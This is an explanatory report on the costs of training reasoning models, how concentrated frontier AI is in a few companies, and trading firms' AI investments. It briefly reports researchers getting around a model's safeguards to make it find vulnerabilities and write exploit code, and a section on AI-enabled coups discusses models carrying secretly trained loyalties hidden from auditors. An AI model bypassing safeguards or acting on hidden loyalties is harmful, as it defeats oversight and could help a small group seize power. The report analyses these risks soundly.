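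R1's $294,000 likewise excludes the cost of DeepSeek-V3-Base. Adding V3's reported cost brings the total for the final runs to about $5.9 million. This still leaves out the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used a different set of chips. DeepSeek also lists no cost for training the six distilled models, or for the long reinforcement learning run on Qwen 32B that it compared them with. For V3, DeepSeek explicitly excludes earlier research and tests of the architecture, algorithms and data.

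Failed and repeated runs are hard to price because few developers report them. The Olmo team did, at least for its largest model. It ran each post-training stage several times because, it explains, theory is still too weak to predict good settings, especially for reinforcement learning. For one fine-tuning stage, it trained four versions at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The search took 36,864 GPU-hours, more than 5,000 times s1's training. The final reinforcement learning runs lasted about five days, of which the team lost at least one to unstable equipment. Even the Olmo figure excludes the research on smaller models that produced the method.

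None of these totals includes salaries, and renting is possible only if somebody else has bought the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, that cluster would cost about $61 million before buildings and power. An owner can spread the cost over many projects, and a renter can avoid it only if enough chips are available in one place.

For someone who wants to change the behaviour of a downloaded model, the price of the last run is close to the real cost, but it is very weak evidence of who could have built that model. Distillation is so cheap because a strong teacher model already exists. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on computing to make its 800,000 examples, or little more than a cent each.

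### Did the training create the ability?

If reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, a $14 run is cheap only because someone else paid for the pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this for reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. This is an ordinary score when *k* is 1, but when *k* is in the hundreds it indicates how many of the problems a model can solve at all.

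For mathematics, the researchers compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

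Suppose, to see how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls, that a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%. Given 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is about 96%. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on A to 90%. But the model solves B so rarely during training that it gradually stops using the approach that worked, and its success rate on B falls to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, and pass@256 drops to 50%.

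Distillation, by contrast, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model approaches from R1 that it did not produce on its own. Yue and colleagues compared the base model with the version DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the distilled version solved clearly more problems at every *k*.

With a high *k*, a model can succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes on the hardest problems. For the base model on AIME 2024, they found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because random guesses would almost never pass a full set of software tests. Their direct evidence that the base model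 already contains the trained model's solutions is more limited, since it comes from only two AIME problems with 16 responses each.

A more practical objection is that the base model's wider range is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of 256 answers is right. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten is useful to people, even if its base model could have found the same solution by chance. The finding is about where the ability came from, and the improvement is still real.

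The result may also depend on the amount of training. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had gone through 832 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. A project called ProRL gives some reason to think they would. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Papers from 2026 still disagree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can go beyond the base model if the problems come in a suitable order, while *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* holds that reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours and does not teach new capabilities.

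The case is clearer for s1. Muennighoff and colleagues think that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability the model already has. Only 53.6% of their thousand example solutions were correct by their own automatic grading, yet the model's AIME 2024 score nearly doubled, which strongly supports their view. Examples with so many errors are a poor way to teach mathematics, but they can still show a model how to work at length and check itself.

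### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when it was trained with rewards given at random, for the format of an answer alone, or for wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The model therefore made nearly three-quarters of the gain without any information about which answers were right.

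The effect was largely specific to Qwen. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same treatment, and even Qwen's gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, an exam that took place after the model's release. *Checking the Checkers* compares three explanations:

- GRPO's clip function may favour habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, and this habit tends to go with correct answers.
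- The model may have seen the test. When researchers showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark free of such overlap, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model to retrieve memorised answers.
- Strong models may simply benefit more. One group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to carry a useful signal, and it found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

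The studies used different prompts, clipping and models, so they don't settle the question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt also matters. It trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The result differed sharply depending on whether the string came with a request to solve a mathematics problem. The request alone can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

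These results weaken any claim about a cheap training method if the evidence for it comes from Qwen and an old benchmark. They cast much less doubt on R1, which started from a different base model and did nearly as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one. The Olmo team has since published a base model along with its training data. It also published a set of reinforcement learning problems, after removing overlaps with that data, so that others can test new methods without this doubt.

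### How noisy are the tests?

Many of the cheap reproductions used scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 as their main evidence. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. A difference of two or three problems between models therefore means little.

The comparison behind s1's most famous claim is imprecise. On AIME, the model trained on all 59,000 examples scored 53.3% and the one trained on 1,000 scored 50.0%, but Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one. On MATH-500, the two do seem equal, at 92.8% and 93.0%, but the starting model had already scored 84%, so there was little left to gain.

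*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that recent reasoning models' scores changed with the random seed, the wording of the prompt, and even the hardware and software used for the test. It re-evaluated the models under one standard procedure and found that most of the reported gains from reinforcement learning were modest, while the gains from fine-tuning on reasoning traces held up better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Qwen's mathematics models are especially sensitive to the prompt. If researchers leave out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, the score before training can shift substantially, and a method may then get credit for a gain that comes from little more than teaching the model the expected format.

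DeepSeek reduced part of this noise by averaging 64 attempts per AIME problem, and R1-Zero's gain on that exam is far too large to be due to chance. The doubts mostly concern the small improvements on small models that most inexpensive projects reported.

### Reinforcement learning at scale

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), a project carried out mostly at Meta, is the most thorough public study of how larger compute budgets affect results. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. At $2 per GPU-hour, the study would cost more than $800,000, and these newer chips rent for more than $2 an hour.

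The researchers found that the share of test problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as training compute, *C*, grows:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the score at the start, *A* is the ceiling the score approaches, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, where *M* is 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 2. After 2,000 hours it reaches 40%, after 4,000 hours 52%, and after 16,000 hours 59.4%. Another 16,000 hours of the same training would add only about half a point, so to improve the score much further, a developer has to raise the ceiling.

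Khatri and colleagues found that training methods have different performance ceilings, and that a method that looks better with little compute can end up worse with a lot. Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer reasoning traces also raised it, although they slowed early progress. A larger model helped most clearly. Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 expert subnetworks, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Many popular refinements mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

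A team with a small budget may never train long enough to tell which method is best. The researchers generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their curve fits because early results made the fits less stable, and those hours alone are many times the entire training of s1 and Sky-T1. But the study's curves predicted later results well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched its course up to 100,000. A small team could therefore use published curves to choose a method, at least in mathematics, where the researchers did most of their tests. They measured progress on problems from the same collection as the training set, so the curves are less certain to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks.

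Frontier developers have meanwhile rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

### Matching a level and going beyond it

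R1 shows that matching the frontier need not cost hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek came close to o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, with final runs that would have cost about $5.9 million at rental prices. The Olmo team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, adding about $226,000 to the $2.75 million. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as R1. It is much smaller than R1 and its training data is published, but it did far worse on graduate-level science (57.5% against 71.5%). By the end of 2025, reaching R1's level in mathematics from scratch cost roughly $3 million, plus research and staff.

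A team that starts from someone else's weights and reasoning traces needs far less money, but distillation requires a stronger teacher model, which nobody at the frontier has. The short reinforcement learning runs that small teams can afford mainly make existing abilities more reliable. To go further, a developer probably needs a stronger base model, longer traces and much more reinforcement learning, and it has to pay for failed attempts too.

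The boundary is less firm in narrow fields. Once DeepSeek had a strong base model, R1-Zero gained most of its mathematical skill from about $200,000 of reinforcement learning. If developers keep publishing base models of that quality, a modestly funded laboratory with a good automatic checker might surpass the best closed model in one specialty. It could not do so in every field, and its starting point would still depend on the latest model a richer developer had chosen to release.

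## How concentrated is frontier AI in a few companies?

Few developers can afford to build a frontier model, but the degree of concentration depends on whether one measures compute, capital, revenue or access to the best models, since each can be concentrated without the others. Five technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, and two developers received most of the venture capital invested in American start-ups in the first half of 2026. Yet the leading laboratories probably used less than half of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they compete hard on price. Access is the least stable of the four measures because a developer or a government can withdraw a model overnight.

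### Compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The data have gaps and exclude chips smuggled into China.

The owners of the chips are often not the companies that train frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, so Epoch estimates use separately from ownership. It counts in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, which cover research, training and serving customers:

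| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where most of the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company |
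| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have led, but their lead over everyone else is clearer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which compute about as fast as H100s, so OpenAI had roughly 850 times as much computing power as those chips provided.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five laboratories used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the laboratories used 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the true share was probably under half, though it calls its estimates tentative. Other companies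 use the rest for less prominent language models, video and advertisement recommendations, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

A company can build a very large cluster with a small share of the world's chips. SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 for Anthropic. Together, these sites had more than 6% of the computing power then running.

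The trend also points towards concentration. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and keep quadrupling while the total keeps tripling. After *n* years their share is

20% × (4/3)^*n*

which comes to 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that such growth can last. Once the two companies had absorbed the spare chips, they could grow only as fast as the industry made new ones. Spending is already huge: Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Two years of data are also too few to establish a stable trend.

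### Capital and revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. But this covers only venture capital in one country over six months. Google and Meta can fund their laboratories from their other businesses, and Chinese developers can raise money at home. The figure is therefore better evidence that American investors have concentrated their money in two companies than that nobody else can finance a frontier model.

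The sums raised have since become too large for venture capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, and early trading briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, it would take in $67.8 billion over a year, slightly less than the payments due, before salaries and other expenses. A newcomer would have to compete for chips with a company that can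 make commitments on this scale, but those commitments also make Anthropic dependent on rapid growth.

Selling shares to the public spread ownership of Anthropic but not control. The seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

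The leading companies also have large stakes in one another's success. Amazon and Google each hold shares in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both rent chips to it. Google also competes with Anthropic through DeepMind. SpaceXAI, another competitor, has agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. There are therefore fewer independent centres of power than there are laboratories.

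Revenue looks more competitive. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, though the two have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI had fallen behind earlier in the year and recovered partly by cutting prices aggressively. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, well below the $70 billion in another report. Two months later it was still about $50 billion, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

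OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion exceeded its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million from operations, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. A company with a secure monopoly would not normally cut prices while losing money, so these results suggest competition. That competition may not last, because a company may also accept losses now in the hope of dominating later.

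These figures leave out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, so they aren't market shares, but they do show how many large organisations have come to rely on the same supplier. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Many of them may also buy from its competitors.

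### Access to the best models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general sale. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it rates the model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction may well be sensible, but it gave a few organisations an ability that their competitors and most governments lacked.

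Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

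The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that result. If it is correct, the order took a leading model away from customers while the ability that had caused the alarm remained available in other models.

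Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that put the number at around 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials can use that access to find dangers before the models reach the public, but it also adds the government to the small group that sees the strongest models first.

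China may adopt restrictions of its own. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times) reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials had not decided whether to impose limits or how broad they would be. Two people familiar with the talks said the Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use Mythos against China. A company in a third country could therefore lose access to the best American and Chinese models.

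The strictest way to restrict a model is to release it to nobody. Every developer does this for a while, because it has to test a model before selling it, so what matters is how long it waits and what it does with the model in the meantime. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. That case establishes a gap of months in one field. Gaps that last longer or cover more fields are hard to rule out, because outsiders cannot test a model they do not know exists.

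### Why so few companies stay at the frontier

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the result. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, and Epoch estimates that about half of its compute went to research and training, which would be about $8 billion. That is $8 for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users. A competitor with 10 million users would have to spend $800 per user to match it. This gives the largest companies a great advantage, although a follower doesn't have to spend the whole sum. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and a follower can skip many of those experiments.

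Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) add two more causes in *Beyond Monoliths*: competition for scarce data and talent, and users' habit of taking every question to a single service, which keeps good specialist models from finding customers. They offer little evidence for either. Their paper promotes a system that sends each question to the most suitable of many models, an approach associated with Martian, the company where several of them work.

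The shortage of chips adds to the advantage of large companies. Revenue from a popular model pays for more chips to build and serve the next one. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google, and its agreement with SpaceXAI will cost up to $15 billion a year. The price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. That increase also raises costs for small teams. Olmo 3's $2.75 million of computing, for example, would cost about $3.6 million at the higher price.

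A newcomer also needs electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes, and the company expects to exceed 10 gigawatts in 2027. But chips and power do not guarantee a leading model. Google owns more computing power than any other company, and in May 2026 Epoch still judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at programming tasks that a model carries out on its own. SpaceXAI had enough capacity to rent some to its competitors.

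User data may also help, because a company that runs its own service can study where its model fails and what people try to do with it. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines learns much less. It is less certain how much such data improves a model's reasoning, since R1-Zero learned mathematics from automatic checking, without any users.

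The last mechanism is that a developer can use its own model to speed up its research. This could matter most, and it is the hardest to measure. Suppose two laboratories work at the same pace, with one four months ahead, and the leader builds a model that doubles its research speed. By the time the follower builds an equivalent four months later, the leader has done eight months of work at the old pace. The follower is still four months behind, but those months now contain twice as much progress. A steady lag in months can therefore hide a growing difference in ability. If the leader had sold the model immediately, the follower could have used it too, and the difference would have stayed the same.

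The doubling is an assumption. Faster programming does not double the pace of research if the laboratory still has to wait for chips to run its experiments, so the mechanism still depends on compute.

### From a few companies to a seizure of power

So far the harm from concentration might be high prices, unreliable access or slow innovation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a much worse one, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a country. Their argument rests on four premises:

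1. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to carry out orders, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, so the group would no longer need their consent.
3. Such systems could be loyal to particular people. A head of state might openly demand this, or someone inside a developer might secretly train a loyalty into models that the army and government later adopt.
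4. A few people could gain exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattack or weapons design.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) bears mainly on the fourth premise. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception and related dangers, describes a company that uses its best models in-house to automate AI research, with each model helping to build a better one. The company might pull far ahead without launching a product or hiring so many researchers that outsiders would notice. It could hold great power before any regulator, competitor or voter knew of it.

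History supports the first premise well. For example, the Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament. The second premise is mostly about future systems. It already holds to some extent for cyberattacks, if Anthropic's description of Mythos is accurate, but governing a country against its people's will takes much more than breaking into computers. The third is hard to assess from outside because an auditor would have to find a behaviour that its makers had deliberately hidden.

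The events of June 2026 bear on the fourth premise, and they make a seizure of power by a company look less likely for now. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos, so Anthropic was not its only user. Anthropic also runs its models on rented chips, which gives the chips' owners some power over it. Google doesn't have this constraint because it owns its laboratory, chips and data centres. But any of these companies would still have to contend with a government that took two models out of use in a single evening.

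The same events are less reassuring about governments. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might misuse AI, and the Commerce Department showed that one government could remove a leading model from users everywhere with a single letter. A government with that power and early access of its own could in principle keep a capability for itself and deny it to others. Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States intended this, and it lifted the order in less than three weeks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law setting out a transparent and fair procedure, which would make the power harder to abuse.

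### How much does competition help?

Competition does a lot to ease the economic worry, because customers who can easily switch are hard to exploit, even if only a handful of companies can afford to lead. On Epoch's index of model capability, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Newcomers also keep arriving. Moonshot came near the leading American models with Kimi K3, and so did Z.ai with GLM-5.2, which sells at a fraction of their price. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months, which amounts to roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

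Competition is a weaker defence against a seizure of power. A competitor can resist one only if it has a comparable model at the right moment, knows what is happening and is willing to act. Rankings of known models cannot establish whether competitors have comparable models, because a developer may have a better one in-house. Four months might be long enough for a coup, even if it is a short wait for a customer. All five laboratories in Epoch's table are American companies or belong to one, so the US government could put pressure on all of them at once.

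More competitors also mean more places where someone could attempt such a plot. If each of five companies independently had a 1% chance of harbouring one, the chance of at least one plot would be nearly 5%. Competition can reduce the chance that a plot succeeds, but only if the other companies are actually independent, which is doubtful when they share landlords and shareholders.

The American government cannot give orders to foreign developers, but a strong model in Hangzhou or Beijing does little to help an American court or legislature restrain its own government unless that court or legislature can obtain and run the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several institutions access to powerful systems, along with rules against using AI for a coup and audits for hidden loyalties, none of which is guaranteed by a market with five strong sellers.

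## What changes when a hedge fund or trading firm holds frontier AI?

A trading firm can profit from a model without selling access to it, so it has less reason than an AI developer to release one.

The debate often runs together three kinds of firm:

- A hedge fund invests money for clients, mostly institutions and wealthy people, and takes a fee and a share of the profits. High-Flyer, the fund behind DeepSeek, is one.
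- A proprietary trading firm trades with its own money and keeps all the profit, so it has no clients who might ask how it works.
- A market maker constantly offers both to buy and to sell. If it buys a share at $99.75 and sells it at $100.25, it earns the 50 cents between them, called the spread. It loses money if the price falls while it holds the share, so it needs good short-term predictions.

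One firm can belong to more than one group. Jane Street trades its own money and also makes markets. Ken Griffin founded both the hedge fund Citadel and Citadel Securities, a separate company that Fortune (2026) calls a market-making giant. Many of these firms are "quants", meaning they trade on the predictions of statistical models.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer started in 2015 and managed about 100 billion yuan by 2021. It began building computing clusters long before ChatGPT made chips scarce. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with the fund's co-founder Liang Wenfeng, reports that the first cluster had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. The second cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, when most people in the industry saw no need for so many. At an illustrative fee of 2% a year, a fund of High-Flyer's size would collect 2 billion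 yuan annually, so six months of fees would pay for the second cluster.

The fund's engineers also saved money by using a cheaper version of the A100 that fits a standard slot and writing their own software to move data between the chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that this gave 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system for less than 60% of the power, and roughly halved the construction cost.

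Liang told his interviewer that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing, and that the other cards were for exploring what AI could do, out of curiosity. He set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 because, he said, its models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer lent it staff and gave it access to the chips.

Liang Wenfeng has given several reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models. In 2023 he said he wanted even small developers to have cheap access, so that a few people and companies would not monopolize the technology. A year later, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he gave more practical reasons. He argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's staff as its lasting advantage, and said publishing strengthened it because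 talented researchers like to see others build on their work. He also wanted other companies to develop products on DeepSeek's models, and said that it would not switch to closed source.

These reasons suit a company that is behind, because it gives up little by publishing. If DeepSeek ever has the best model in the world, publishing it would hand that lead to competitors, and Liang's commitment to openness would be harder to keep.

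DeepSeek has also outgrown the hedge fund. It took no outside money before 2026. High-Flyer funded it throughout, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, while The Information reports that the money came from Liang's personal wealth. In June 2026 it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang and 10 billion from the internet company Tencent. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The only exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and received voting rights.

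Accounts differ on why Liang changed his mind about raising money. CIW says researchers were leaving for better-paid jobs, and a formal valuation would let DeepSeek offer them share options to stay. The Information reports that DeepSeek was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos. Both explanations suggest that the resources behind R1 were no longer enough for DeepSeek to keep up.

Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition between the United States and China spread online. DeepSeek has since completed the round. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) puts DeepSeek's implied value at $86 billion and Liang's stake at 67.4%, down from 81.65% in June. The company is preparing for a possible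 stock-market listing in 2027.

Liang therefore still decides whether DeepSeek stays open. He has promised investors that it will keep developing open-source technology, but Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* adds that some of them want it to charge users in more ways. DeepSeek already earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay to use its models on its own servers, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. These businesses pay even though anyone can download the published weights and avoid paying DeepSeek.

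### Jane Street's stakes and chips

Jane Street has invested in AI on a larger scale without founding a laboratory like DeepSeek. The fullest account of its Anthropic stake is *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* by the Chinese technology writer 桦林舞王 (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned shares in Anthropic when it collapsed in 2022. In March 2024 its administrators sold about two-thirds of them for $884 million, at a price that valued Anthropic at about $16.6 billion, and Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth. By May 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, and Jane Street's paper gain was more than 50 times its investment, according to the article.

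That multiple is probably too high. Dividing one valuation by the other gives 58, but Anthropic issued new shares between the two valuations, so each old share rose by less. The article also values Jane Street's private AI investments at about $20 billion, mostly in Anthropic. If the $20 billion figure is right, the firm must have bought more elsewhere, because the FTX shares alone would account for only about $5 billion.

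The same article describes the stake as a flywheel, in which Anthropic builds better models, Jane Street uses them to trade better, and the profits pay for more investment in AI. But Jane Street's competitors can buy the same models. A shareholder would gain a trading advantage only from earlier or better access, which an ordinary stake doesn't provide. Nor does it provide control, since the founders can outvote the other shareholders.

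Jane Street's spending on computing is easier to document. In April 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced that Jane Street had committed to spend about $6 billion on its services and had bought $1 billion of its shares. The purchase made the firm CoreWeave's fifth-largest shareholder, according to CNA's *Jane Street signs $6 billion AI cloud deal with CoreWeave, boosts stake*. In September Jane Street agreed to pay another provider, Crusoe, about $13 billion over five years, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026). Jane Street's competitor Hudson River Trading signed a multibillion-dollar agreement with CoreWeave in August.

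The Crusoe contract alone comes to $2.6 billion a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 148,000 chips running around the clock, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run more than 450 times a year. The annual amount is about a sixth of what OpenAI reportedly spent on rented computing in 2025. Jane Street could clearly afford to train a strong general model, but the contracts do not show that it is training one.

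### Trading firms as builders and customers

The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* lists Hudson River Trading, XTX Markets, Optiver and Capital Fund Management among the firms with their own AI laboratories. Financial firms make up nearly half of the top-tier sponsors of the December 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. New PhDs in the field typically earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at a quant firm. They also accept secrecy about their work; a recruiter at G-Research, a London trading firm, says its researchers can tell friends at OpenAI only that they "did something".

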